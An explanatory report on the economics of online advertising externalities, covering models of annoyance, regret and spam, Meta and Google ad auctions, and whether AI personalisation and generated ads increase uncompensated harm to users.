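# Advertising externalities of online platforms, and whether AI personalisation amplifies them

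## What is an advertising externality?

Most large online platforms, such as search engines, social networks and video sites, charge their users nothing and earn their money by selling advertising space alongside their content. AT&T ran what is probably the first banner ad in 1994, and 44% of the people who saw it clicked. Digital advertising in the United States came to an estimated $257.7 billion in 2023, according to *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* by Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti. Digital advertising accounts for about two thirds of American advertising revenue and some 97% of Facebook's revenue.

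Unlike a billboard's owner, an online platform can use data about people to choose who sees a given ad, which is called targeting. AI personalisation goes further by using machine learning to choose, write or voice an ad for one particular person. Companies pay for both because they hope to sell more. But the ads also harm people through lost time, irritation, leaked data, higher prices, purchases they regret and sometimes fraud, and some of those harmed never saw an ad. Economists analyse harms of this kind as externalities, though not all of them qualify.

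### The cost that is missing from the decision

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than those who decide on an action, and that they do not take into account. A man who mows his lawn at seven on a Sunday morning weighs the petrol and effort against the pleasure of short grass, but ignores his neighbour's lost sleep. *Externalities*, Helbling's primer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the textbook case of pollution. The factory owner considers the costs of production, but not the medical bills paid by the family near the smokestack. Because the owner's private cost is lower than the cost to society, the factory produces too much.

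Economists have two classic answers to externalities. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed taxing the polluter by the amount of the harm. In 1960 Ronald Coase pointed out that the parties might strike a deal instead (the neighbour could pay the factory to cut its smoke), so long as property rights are clear, bargaining is easy and neither side knows more than the other. Advertising meets these conditions poorly. Nobody clearly owns the right to an undisturbed screen, no user can negotiate with thousands of advertisers, and the platform knows far more than users do about what it does with their data. The sums at stake for each person are also tiny. Moradi and colleagues point to the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which Facebook's parent company settled for $725 million in 2022, only a few dollars per affected user. Harms like this can add up to a large harm to society without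 giving anyone enough reason to bargain.

The purest example of an advertising externality comes from Bagwell's (2003) survey of the field, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, in which someone cannot avoid seeing an ad they find objectionable on a passing bus. Bagwell suggests that there may be too many such ads for the same reason that there is too much smoke. In his account, firms run them because they appeal to some viewers, and "innocent bystanders" suffer as the ads reach those viewers. If that is right, better targeting should reduce this harm, since fewer bystanders would see the ads.

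### Who decides, and who pays

People who argue about online ads tend not to distinguish between harm to third parties, harm to users that costs the platform nothing, and mistakes that users make at their own expense, though each requires different evidence.

Third parties are people outside the deal, such as a woman whose brother loses their mother's savings to an advertised investment scam, or a man whom an advertiser can profile because his friends shared their data. They may never have used the app, in which case they can't punish the platform by leaving it.

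Users are, in a sense, customers of an ad-funded service. The service is a two-sided platform, a business that connects two groups, here users and advertisers, and sets the terms for both. One of the main terms it sets is the ad load, the share of what a user sees that is advertising. Suppose one more ad an hour would earn the platform 1 cent and cost the user 3 cents' worth of irritation. If enough irritated users leave to cost the platform 2 cents in later revenue, it drops the ad, because harming users now reduces its own income. If they stay because all their friends are there, and the platform loses only a fifth of a cent, it runs the ad. Users also stay when they don't notice a harm, such as a data leak they have never heard of.

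The usual reply, that users agreed to put up with ads in return for a free service, is partly right. A user who knows how much the ads harm her, and still thinks the service is worth having, is compensated with videos or news. But that doesn't mean each ad is worth the harm it does, as the 3-cent ad shows, and the reply doesn't apply to harms she never knew about.

An internality is a harm people do to themselves by mistake. In *Regulating Internalities*, Allcott and Sunstein (2015) model a person who gets true value *v* from a purchase but decides on the basis of *d = v − b*, where *b* is a bias, and buys whenever *d* exceeds the price. Suppose a lamp costs $40 and is worth $30 to a buyer, but an ad leads him to expect $50 of value, so *b* is −20. He buys it and ends up $10 worse off. The algebra would be the same if *b* stood for harm to a neighbour, and so would Pigou's remedy, a tax equal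 to the size of *b*. Allcott and Sunstein therefore describe internalities as "externalities that individuals impose on themselves".

In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015), Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley raise a political objection to regulation that rests on "some deficiency in the consumers themselves rather than any failure in the marketplace". They think it detaches policy from any objective notion of the public good. Allcott and Sunstein try to limit that danger by relying on people's own choices. When those choices differ between settings, they trust the one that is informed, considered and active, and that reflects long-run wishes over momentary impulse. Their framework does not justify intervention when a person has gathered all the relevant information and still disagrees with the regulator.

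In advertising, though, someone else often causes the consumer's mistake. Allcott and Sunstein's main case is energy efficiency, where a car buyer may not think about fuel costs. In the lamp example, an advertiser paid to raise the buyer's expectations. His $10 loss is an internality of his own decision to buy, but an externality of the advertiser's and platform's decision to show him the ad, because they do not bear the loss unless he returns the lamp or stops trusting the site. Mannix and Dudley raise a serious objection to rules about what he may buy, but it is much weaker against rules about what advertisers may do to him.

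### When a higher price is a loss

Ads can also raise prices, but some of what consumers lose as a result is a transfer to the seller rather than a welfare loss. Consumer surplus is what a product or service is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. Suppose 100 people buy a gadget that costs $10 to make, and advertising lets the seller raise the price from $20 to $25. Ninety still buy, so they lose $450 of consumer surplus and the seller gains $450. The other ten valued the gadget at, say, $22.50 each and no longer buy it. Each missing sale loses $12.50, the difference between what the gadget was worth to the buyer and what it cost to make. Nobody receives the resulting $125, so only that amount is a welfare loss in the economist's sense. The $450 may still matter a great deal for distribution if the buyers are poor and the shareholders are not.

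Ads that mislead some users can also raise prices for users who are not misled. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which some users think ads are more informative than they are. Their inflated demand leads the firm to charge all users more.

Money also moves between businesses. Moradi and colleagues give the example of a firm that sells golfing merchandise. It used to advertise in golf magazines, where it competed mostly with similar firms. Now that platforms can find golfers anywhere on the web, the firm also competes for their attention with sellers of sports cars and Italian shoes, and may pay more to reach them. Any extra payment is a transfer to the platform.

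Advertising wastes real resources when rivals' ads cancel each other out, which Alfred Marshall called the combative side of advertising. Bagwell describes a study by Lambin of 107 brands in eight Western European countries that gives this some support. It found that a brand's ads raised its own sales and that rivals tended to respond with ads of their own, but there was only limited evidence that the industry as a whole sold more. If the ads mostly cancelled out, much of the labour that went into them did little for society.

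A free service has no price to subtract and no sales record from which to work out its value. Economists therefore ask for a person's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which she would give the service up. If she would want $30 to give up a social network for a month, and $33 to give up the same network without ads, the ads cost her $3. This method captures only the harms she knows about, so it measures annoyance much better than harm from leaked data or misplaced trust.

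### Do ads mislead, inform or please?

Economists have disagreed for about a century about what ads do to people, and whether a purchase that follows an ad counts as a mistake depends on the answer. Bagwell divides their views into three groups.

The persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, holds that ads change people's tastes. Dorothea Braithwaite argued in 1928 that ads lead people to buy the wrong quantities of things that do not suit them. She showed that if buyers are judged by the tastes they had before the ad, a monopolist's advertising can leave them better off only if the price falls. Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1950 that because consumers receive ads free, attached to something else, they have no market in which to show how much advertising they want, and there is no reason to expect the right amount. He granted that ads carry some information, but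 noted that it comes from an interested party and thought ads a wasteful way to convey it. John Kenneth Galbraith went further and saw modern advertising as a way to create wants in a passive public.

Phillip Nelson replied in the 1970s that ads inform even when they contain no facts. Buyers can judge the quality of some products, which he called experience goods, only by using them. Ads remind people of what they bought before, which helps a firm most if they liked it, so heavy advertising suggests quality. Firms also have an incentive to aim their ads at the people who will value the product most. Much of today's case for targeting is the same argument, with better data expected to improve match quality, meaning the fit between the advertised product and the person who sees the ad. Nelson argued that the firms with the best offers gain most from advertising even if consumers respond to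 ads unthinkingly. Richard Schmalensee pointed out in 1978 that if bad products are cheaper to make, their sellers may earn more on each extra sale and so have more reason to advertise.

In 1993, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy instead treated tastes as fixed and advertising as one of the things people have tastes about. In their model, more advertising makes a product more enjoyable to own, as when a famous watch confers more prestige than an obscure one. The ad itself may be pleasant or unpleasant. If it is unpleasant, the advertiser has to compensate people for watching it, for example with a television programme. On this complementary view, a monopolist may even advertise too little, because it cannot charge for all the enjoyment its ads create. Bagwell notes that the model assumes people choose to see ads, which they don't in the bus example.

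Decades of research have not settled which view of advertising is right. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson studied 41 consumer-goods industries and found higher profits in those that advertised more. The persuasive view predicts this, but profitable firms may simply have more reason to advertise. Lester Telser found only a very weak link between advertising and market concentration in 42 industries, and in food, soap and cosmetics, market shares were less stable where advertising was heavier. Bagwell concludes that no single view holds in all settings. Acemoglu and colleagues build this into their model, where ads inform some users and mislead others, which seems the right starting point for analysing targeted ads.

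It also means that sales figures alone cannot reveal the harm, because they record sales to well-informed and misled buyers in the same way. One alternative is to ask buyers whether they regret a purchase once they know the product. Moradi and colleagues report a field experiment by Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti in which people who newly installed an ad blocker had fewer purchase regrets, while people who removed theirs became more dissatisfied with what they had recently bought. Regret is a rough measure, because people also regret purchases that no ad prompted, and a buyer who never learns that a better lamp was on sale for half the price will not regret missing it.

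### A yardstick for amplification

AI amplifies an advertising externality if the uncompensated harm is greater than it would be on the same platform with ads that AI did not personalise.

Regretted purchases are one example. In a hypothetical case, a platform shows 1,000 ads, and 2% of them lead to a purchase. Buyers regret a quarter of those purchases and lose $20 on each one they regret.

| | Purchases | Share regretted | Regrets | Harm |
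|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI personalisation | 20 | 25% | 5 | $100 |
| AI doubles purchases, regretted share unchanged | 40 | 25% | 10 | $200 |
| AI doubles purchases, regretted share falls | 40 | 10% | 4 | $80 |

Harm here is the number of ads times the purchase rate, times the share of purchases regretted, times the average loss per regretted purchase. If AI doubles purchases and the other factors stay the same, the regretted share has to fall below 12.5%, half its original level, before harm shrinks. So a study can't establish whether AI increases harm by measuring only sales or only the regretted share.

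Harm can grow even when people are better off overall. If purchases double and the regretted share stays at a quarter, the number of satisfied buyers rises from 15 to 30. If each of them gains $10, their total gain rises by $150 while the harm rises by $100. The externality is still larger, because satisfied buyers do not compensate the others. A full refund would compensate a buyer, and that purchase would no longer count. Some of each $20 loss may become the seller's profit, but it still counts as harm because the buyer did not knowingly agree to hand it over. A buyer who pays an openly higher price does agree, so price rises count only through the sales they prevent, and the money that changes hands should be recorded separately.

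If better matching makes each ad slot more valuable, the platform may have reason to add slots, so the number of ads could rise above a thousand. With 1,500 ads, a 4% purchase rate and a regretted share of one tenth, people make 60 purchases and regret six. The total harm is $120, which is more than without AI, even though the average ad does less harm.

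## How does a platform decide which ad a person sees, and what has AI changed?

When someone opens Instagram or searches on Google, the platform runs an auction for the ad space on their screen. Software places the bids, estimates how likely the person is to click or buy, and picks a winner, all in a fraction of a second. Platforms were personalising ads with machine learning long before chatbots. But recent models base their predictions on much longer records of behaviour, and AI tools now also choose audiences, make ads and talk to customers.

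### From millions of ads to one

Suppose a shoe shop wants to advertise on Facebook. It makes an ad and tells Meta, Facebook's parent company, what result it wants (sales, say), how much it will spend and who may see the ad. Facebook reviews ads before running them, according to *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), a study of political advertising on the site. If the shop allows every adult in the country to see the ad, Meta chooses the small fraction who will.

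When Maria, who is in that audience, opens the app, a Meta system called Andromeda first cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates. Examining every ad would take too long, so Andromeda arranges them in a layered index, something like a library catalogue, and searches only the sections that look promising for Maria.

The platform then predicts how Maria will respond to each candidate ad. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes splitting this work between two models. Ahead of time, a large model condenses Maria's history, including thousands of clicks, views and purchases, into a set of numbers that Meta stores. When she opens the app, a faster model combines those numbers with her latest activity and the details of each ad to estimate the chance that she will do what the advertiser wants. Meta's engineers found that a varied history, with views and clicks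 as well as purchases, gave better predictions than a history of one kind of action.

Meta then ranks the ads. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) gives the formula:

*total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality*

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that Maria takes the action the advertiser wants. Multiplying the bid by this rate makes sense for the platform, because an offer of $100 per sale is worth nothing if she will never buy. The quality term combines user feedback with predictions based on the ad's image and text. Meta's software usually sets the bid too, using the advertiser's budget and preferences, so Meta usually calculates every term in its own auction.

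The ad with the highest total value wins. Its advertiser pays only the minimum it needed to win, not its full bid, according to *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of how to measure the effects of advertising. Advertisers can choose to pay each time the ad appears, for each click or for other actions, according to Meta's *Bidding* (2025).

Finally, Maria's response becomes data for the next prediction. Meta continually retrains its largest ad model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), and uses it to help train hundreds of smaller models that serve ads (Meta, 2025). GEM learns from how people respond to both ads and ordinary posts across apps, so a video ad that Maria watches on Instagram can affect which ads she sees on Facebook.

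Google's search ads work in much the same way. *Ad Rank* lists the main factors in an ad's score, including the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, and the context of the search, such as the person's location and device. Google recalculates the score at every search, and the calculation can include the expected click rate, according to *About Ad Rank*. Ads also have to clear a minimum score to appear, and Google sets a higher minimum for lower-quality ads, according to *Ad Rank thresholds*.

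### How a harmful ad can win

Suppose two ads with equal quality scores compete for one slot, and each advertiser bids what it earns from a sale. Ad A's advertiser bids $10 per sale and the person has a 1% chance of buying, so A is worth 10 cents in the auction. Ad B's advertiser bids $8 and the person has a 2% chance of buying, so B is worth 16 cents. A's buyers get roughly what they paid for. B's product leaves each buyer $5 worse off, an expected loss of 10 cents each time the ad appears.

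B wins and has to pay $5 per sale to match A's 10 cents, since 2% of $5 is 10 cents. On average, the platform receives 10 cents, B's seller keeps 6 cents and buyers lose 10 cents, for a net benefit of 6 cents. Showing A would have produced 10 cents for its seller and the platform together, with no loss to buyers.

B may even outbid A because of the harm it does. If the $5 is a hidden fee, it is part of the $8 that B's seller earns on each sale, so it raises the amount the seller can afford to bid. Without the fee the seller would earn $3, and even if people were just as likely to buy, B would be worth only 6 cents in the auction and would lose to A.

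The quality term could correct this. If Meta subtracted the expected harm of 10 cents from B's score, B would be left with 6 cents and A would win. The deduction would work like Pigou's tax on a polluter. But Meta would have to know about the $5. *Close Enough?* describes a quality score that uses feedback about the ad, including whether people hide it. Of every 100 people who see B's ad, 98 don't buy and can report only whether the ad annoyed them. The two who do buy may not discover the problem for weeks, and may never tell Facebook. Google's check on the page behind the ad might catch a misleading offer, but it won't catch a lamp that breaks after a month.

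### What happens when the predictions improve

Suppose a new model makes better predictions. It might find people who have a 3% chance of buying B, or it might find a harmless ad, C, that the old model had missed. C's advertiser bids $10, and the ad has a 3% chance of leading to a sale.

| | Bid per sale | Chance of a sale | Value in the auction | Buyers' expected loss | Value minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
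| Ad A | $10 | 1% | 10 cents | 0 | 10 cents |
| Ad B | $8 | 2% | 16 cents | 10 cents | 6 cents |
| Ad B, shown to likelier buyers | $8 | 3% | 24 cents | 15 cents | 9 cents |
| Ad C | $10 | 3% | 30 cents | 0 | 30 cents |

If the model only finds people who are more likely to buy B, their expected loss rises from 10 to 15 cents. The overall benefit also rises, from 6 to 9 cents, because the seller earns $8 on each extra sale while the buyer loses $5. But the externality, measured as uncompensated harm, has grown, and A would still have been the better ad to show.

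If A stays at 10 cents, the platform shows the wrong ad when the chance that a person buys B is between 1.25% and 3.33%. B wins the auction above 1.25%, because $8 times the chance of a sale is then more than 10 cents. But each sale of B is worth only $3 after subtracting the buyer's $5 loss, so B is the better ad overall only above 3.33%. Above that figure, the platform shows the ad with the larger total benefit, but each buyer of B is still $5 worse off.

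If the model finds C, the harm disappears. C beats B even at B's improved 24 cents, buyers lose nothing, and the platform earns more than before because C has to outbid B instead of A.

A real model would help both useful and harmful sellers. A maker of left-handed guitars gains a lot from precise predictions, because without them most people who saw its ads would have no use for the product. A seller of worthless supplements also gains a lot if only one person in a thousand would believe its claims. The formula treats the two sellers alike unless the quality score picks up the buyer's loss.

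### Four jobs for AI

In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that advertisers would eventually give Meta an objective and a budget "and we're gonna do the rest for them", as AdExchanger's *Meta's Revenue Popped 22% YOY In Q2* reported. The rest consists of finding the audience, choosing the ad, producing it and talking with the customer, and AI now does some of each task.

Meta's Advantage+ tools automatically find an audience for ads, divide up the budget and decide where the ads appear. PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* puts the revenue flowing through Advantage+ at an annual rate of more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The 2026 figure is close to a third of Meta's advertising revenue at that quarter's pace. Some advertisers dislike losing control over targeting,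 content and placement, according to PPC Land's *Meta's AI automation draws skepticism from advertisers despite performance claims*. This loss of control also matters for externalities, because advertisers can't take account of harms they don't know about. A shop that asks for women aged 25 to 40 knows whom it is trying to reach, but one that asks only for sales may never learn that most of its buyers were, say, recently bereaved. Meta's software has much more of the relevant information, but it is instructed to find sales.

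Choosing the ad is the oldest of the four jobs, and Meta spends heavily on it. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that the computation used to train GEM grew fourfold in twelve months. In the second quarter of 2026, the company introduced a "Generative Recommender" based on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, called it "a paradigm shift", according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*.

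Meta now also uses people's interactions with AI to personalise ads, according to Swipe Insight's *Meta Uses AI Interactions to Personalize Ads and Content Recommendations*. People tell chatbots things that they would not post or search for. *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that advertising systems may combine conversations with browsing and other signals to infer things that people never said and would not expect a system to work out. For example, a model could guess that someone is getting divorced from their questions about insomnia and one-bedroom flats.

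Producing ads has become very cheap. Late in 2024, Meta said that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month. Amazon offers a "Creative Agent" that uses a brand's product pages and social media to make video ads, according to PPC Land's *Advertising platforms merge behind AI agents as infrastructure scramble intensifies*. Advertisers can use these tools to make many versions of an ad, and the platform's models can then pick one for each person.

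The next step would be to make a new ad for each viewer, which *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes for video. It describes the platform's task as finding the video *v* with the highest *U(v | u, p, c)*, where *U* is how well the video works as advertising for user *u*, product *p* and context *c*. Most systems today search a small pool of finished videos, whereas NextAds would search all the videos a model could generate. Since the larger set contains the smaller one, its best ad must be at least as effective, provided that the system can find it. But *U* measures success for the advertiser, so maximising it does not ensure that the buyer gains too.

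In Xu and colleagues' design, one AI agent plans the video using a profile of the viewer, which might record that she likes humour, watches prices closely or wants to express herself. A second agent makes the video, a third checks it for quality, deception and misuse of private information, and a fourth revises it according to how long she watches and whether she buys. Later ads can continue the story, first suggesting a need and then pressing for a purchase. The design is still a proposal, which Xu and colleagues demonstrated mainly with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and Sora 2, using research datasets and a few simulated users. In their tests, existing models had trouble keeping videos faithful to the product. The check for deception would be important because a video that misdescribes a product could also lead to the regretted purchases in the auction example.

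AI's newest use in advertising is talking with customers. The ICO covers retailers' assistants, general-purpose chatbots that help people find products, agents that act for consumers, and ads placed beside a chatbot's answers. Unlike a banner ad, a shopping assistant can ask what a customer needs and respond to her doubts.

The ICO calls this the third phase of online advertising. In the first, advertisers dealt directly with publishers, and in the second, automated systems bought and sold ad space through a chain of intermediaries. The new tools still rely on those older systems, and the ICO finds that existing data protection law continues to apply. It also says some designs could improve privacy by using fewer intermediaries or less detailed data, depending on how companies build them.

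### What the reported gains measure

Companies mostly report the success of these models in conversions, which are the actions an advertiser wanted, such as purchases, sign-ups or app installations. Meta credits GEM with the first gains in the table below. Meta (2026) gives the figures for its Adaptive Ranking Model, a very large model that ranks ads at the moment of delivery, and PPC Land reports that model's later gain on actions outside Meta's own apps. The latest figures come from VectorShift's summary of Meta's results.

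| Period | Model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | GEM | Conversions up 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed |
| Since the fourth quarter of 2025 | Adaptive Ranking Model | Conversions up 3% and click rate up 5% for targeted users on Instagram |
| First quarter of 2026 | Adaptive Ranking Model, actions outside Meta's apps | Conversion rate up 1.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Generative Recommender and models of user behaviour | Facebook ad clicks up 8.3%, conversions up 15.7% |

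These gains can't be added together, because they cover different apps, users and kinds of action. PPC Land's *Ten hard truths separating AI advertising hype from working systems* also describes a sharp divergence between platforms' claims about AI tools and advertisers' experience. Still, MediaPost reports that Meta's advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier. Meta showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more per ad on average. The 14% doesn't show that ad load rose, since more users or longer visits could account for some of the extra ads.

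Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* argues that users gain as well, because the auction shows them the most relevant ads. This is plausible when people know what they are buying, since an extra purchase is then decent evidence that they wanted the product. Meta likewise says that GEM serves the objectives of both users and advertisers, but the ad improvements it reports for GEM are in clicks and conversions, which don't distinguish satisfied buyers from cheated ones.

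Suppose every conversion was a purchase, and buyers regretted a quarter of their purchases before the 15.7% increase. If the average loss per regretted purchase stayed the same, the regretted share would have to fall below 21.6% for total harm to shrink. We can't tell from Meta's figures whether it fell to 15% or rose to 30%.

Some conversions would have happened without the ad. A man who has already put a pair of shoes in his online basket might have a 30% chance of buying them whether or not he sees an ad. A woman who has never heard of the shop might have a 2% chance if she sees the ad and no chance otherwise. A system that ranks people by their chance of buying will show the ad to the man, even though it has no effect on him. If a new model gets better at identifying people like him, recorded conversions go up but sales do not. That would waste the advertiser's money, and it would mean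 that the benefits and harms to buyers are both smaller than the conversion figures suggest.

Conversions also don't measure the irritation of the 98 people who saw ad B and ignored it, or the sales that a better shop lost to B's seller.

Platforms could collect some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. When Meta tests a new model on some users and keeps the old one for others, it could ask buyers in both groups, a month after their purchase, whether they would buy the same thing again. It could also withhold an advertiser's ads from some people to see how many buy anyway.

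## How much does advertising cost users in time and annoyance?

Most people who see an ad buy nothing and lose only a moment's attention, perhaps with some irritation. But almost everyone who uses an ad-funded service has such losses, so the total could be large. Economists usually analyse these losses as a price.

### A price paid in attention

Viewers of free television put up with ads instead of buying a ticket as they would at a cinema. Anderson and Coate (2005) modelled this in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, and economists now also apply the model to social media. In the model, each ad annoys every viewer by the same amount, and advertisers differ in how much they would pay to reach a viewer. An ad is worth running if the advertiser values it at more than the annoyance it causes, but the broadcaster chooses the number of ads that earns it the most money.

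In the simplest case the audience is fixed, so nobody switches off however many ads there are. Let *a* be the number of ads, as a share of all the ads that anyone would pay to run. The advertisers who value ads most come first, and the last ad is worth 1 − *a* to its advertiser. Each ad causes users annoyance worth *g*. The best level of advertising is where the last ad's value equals the annoyance it causes, so 1 − *a* = *g*, which gives *a* = 1 − *g*.

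A monopolist that charges all advertisers the same price must set it at 1 − *a*, the most that the marginal advertiser will pay. Its revenue is *a*(1 − *a*), which is highest when *a* is 0.5. Viewers' annoyance doesn't affect this result, because annoyed viewers stay.

| Annoyance per ad (*g*) | Best level of ads | Monopolist's level | Net benefit at best level | Net benefit at monopolist's level |
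|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.275 |

Net benefit here is the ads' total value to advertisers minus the total annoyance. The monopolist runs too many ads when they are very annoying and too few when they are only slightly annoying. Anderson and Coate compare the price of an ad to Pigou's tax on a polluter, since the price discourages advertisers from imposing on viewers just as the tax discourages pollution. The right tax would be *g*, but the monopolist charges 0.5 in both rows, and no market force moves that price towards *g*.

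A monopolist can run too few ads because it keeps them scarce to keep their price up. Even so, Anderson and Coate remark that many governments cap advertising on television and radio and that they know of none that subsidises it. If the monopolist could charge each advertiser the full value of its ad, one more ad would no longer lower the price of the others, and with a fixed audience it would run every ad that anyone would pay for. Anderson and Coate find that a monopolist that can price this way always runs too many ads. Online platforms can partly do so because they sell each view separately, although the winner of an auction usually pays less than its full bid.

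The model also assumes that sellers charge exactly what each product is worth to its buyer, so viewers gain nothing from the products they discover. If products are worth more to buyers than they pay, ads are less of a burden on balance.

When viewers can switch to a rival channel, the number of ads also depends on how similar the channels are, because viewers leave more readily if they can get similar programmes elsewhere. For the very annoying ads, where *g* is 0.7 and the best level is 0.3, each of two competing channels runs 0.42 if the most loyal viewers would lose 1 by switching to the other channel's programmes. If they would lose only 0.1, each channel runs 0.12, which is below the best level.

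### Crowded inboxes

A television channel has some reason to limit ads, since it owns the airtime and wants to keep its audience, but nobody limits email in this way. Anderson and de Palma's *Information Congestion* (2008) treats a person's attention as common property, like a fishing ground that anyone may use. Each sender considers its own chance of being read and ignores the messages it crowds out.

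Suppose a woman opens 10 marketing messages a week, chosen at random because she can't tell beforehand which are worth reading. A hundred firms could write to her. The most profitable would earn $1 if she opened its message, and earnings fall evenly to zero for the hundredth. Each message costs 10 cents to send. Firms keep joining until 50 write, because the fiftieth has a one-in-five chance of earning 50 cents, which on average just covers the cost of sending. The 10 messages she opens earn their senders about $7.50, but all 50 cost $5 to send, so the firms' joint profit is about $2.50.

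A tax of 5 cents per message makes the ten least profitable senders drop out, leaving 40. The woman still opens 10 messages, which now earn $8 because they come from more profitable senders. Sending all the messages costs $4, so the firms and the tax office together gain $4 instead of $2.50. If the messages that earn most are also the most useful to her, she gains too, and she may choose to open more.

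Users bear some of the losses from a crowded inbox, since they spend time on messages they didn't want and miss others they would have liked. Anderson and de Palma report that 46% of American bulk mail went unopened to landfill or recycling. They also cite a 2000 telephone survey in which fewer than 15% of television viewers could name an ad from the last break in the programme they had been watching.

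Spam is the extreme case, because sending it costs almost nothing. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts the spammers' benefits at about $300 million, which would reduce the ratio to 67. But the true ratio of harm to profit could be higher than 100, because Rao and Reiley compared American costs with worldwide revenue and did not subtract the spammers' expenses.

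AI tools that make ads cheaply could worsen this kind of congestion, because cheaper messages attract senders who earn less from each one. The danger is greater in email than on Facebook, where new ads compete for the same number of slots unless Meta adds more.

Even a platform that controls its own ad slots shares its users' attention with other platforms. If someone spends ten minutes a day on a small app and two hours elsewhere, most of the ads competing with the app's own are on other sites, and the app has little reason to care if its ads draw attention away from them. In the model in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity* (Anderson and Peitz, 2023), smaller platforms therefore show more ads. When a new platform opens, ads become more of a nuisance on every platform, and in some cases this outweighs the benefit of more choice.

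### Facebook without ads

These models show what could happen, but the size of the cost depends on how much ads annoy people. Since 2013 Facebook has shown no news feed ads to a random 0.5% of its users. It assigns them to this group when they join, and they stay in it for as long as they use Facebook. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared what Facebook was worth to users with and without ads, in a sample of 53,083.

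In spring 2022, Facebook users in 13 countries saw a survey at the top of their feed offering them money to stop using the site for a month. Each person received one offer between $5 and $100, which they could only accept or refuse. To make the choice real, Brynjolfsson and colleagues honoured the offers of some randomly chosen users. They emailed 381 people, of whom 113 stayed off Facebook for the month and collected the money. They estimated the median willingness to accept from the share of users who refused each amount.

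The median was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The gap of about 90 cents is the estimated cost of the ads, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cost of $3.06 to a benefit of $1.25. (The paper labels the interval the other way round, which doesn't fit its own medians.)

The smallest difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was $3.18 a month, about a tenth of the $32 that Facebook was worth to the median user. By coincidence, Facebook's average revenue at the time was also $3.18 per user per month worldwide. It earned more in most of the countries surveyed, averaging $16.10 in the United States and Canada and $5.12 in Europe. A cost of $3.18 would be a fifth of the North American figure and about three fifths of the European one. So the experiment rules out anything like the harm from spam, but it could easily have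 missed a cost that was substantial next to Facebook's revenue.

The survey could also have missed a minority who hate ads. If one user in ten would need $20 a month to put up with ads and the rest didn't care, the average cost would be $2, but the median might move by much less. Some people who hate ads may have left Facebook before the survey could reach them, though there is little sign of this. If ads had driven many people away, the ads group's remaining users should have had newer accounts, but on average they had been on Facebook slightly longer.

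Four of the seven authors work for Meta and have a financial interest in the company, and a fifth worked there during the research. The other two had received unrestricted gifts from it. A finding that ads do users little harm is convenient for Meta, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without its help. Still, the researchers registered the 2022 survey in advance. They also report a result less favourable to ads, that people who saw them spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't.

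Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, studied Facebook's ads without Meta's involvement. They recruited 1,810 American users, who installed a browser extension that could alter the ads they saw. For six weeks the extension only recorded what users did. Then it hid nearly all ads from one group and, for another group, replaced ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group. In the control group for replacement, the extension replaced each ad with the same ad, so that any delay or glitch caused by the software would affect both groups equally.

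Hiding ads cut the ad load by 82%. Over the next six weeks, people looked at 9% more posts and comments and spent 6% more time on Facebook, an extra 39 seconds a day. The increase in time was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis, but became significant when the researchers reduced the influence of a few very heavy users. Dividing 6% by 82% gives an elasticity of about −0.07, so a 1% rise in ad load reduces time on Facebook by about 0.07%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' much larger experiment implies an elasticity of about −0.09.

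Replacing the ads made them less relevant without changing their number or position, and people clicked on them much less. In the first six weeks people spent about as much time on Facebook as before, but over 19 weeks their time fell by 13%, or 1.7 minutes a day, compared with the control group. The researchers suggest that people gradually learned that the ads had become worse. The long-run fall is not statistically significant in the main analysis when standard errors are calculated more cautiously, but it remains significant in a version that gives less weight to heavy users.

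Neither change had a detectable effect on how much money people wanted in exchange for giving up Facebook for four weeks. But the study had so few participants that its estimates were much less precise than Brynjolfsson and colleagues'. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and everyone in the study had joined by responding to a Facebook ad, so the sample probably excluded people who never look at ads.

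### Low annoyance, or nowhere to go?

Removing ads barely changes how much people use Facebook. They may not mind the ads much, or they may mind but stay because their friends do. Either way, the platform has little reason to limit ads for fear of losing users' time. If it raised everyone's ad load by 10%, an elasticity of −0.07 implies that time would fall by 0.7% and users would see about 9% more ads in total. Facebook would earn more unless the price of an ad fell by over 8%. This is close to the fixed-audience case in Anderson and Coate's model, where the monopolist limits ads to keep their price up rather than to avoid annoying users.

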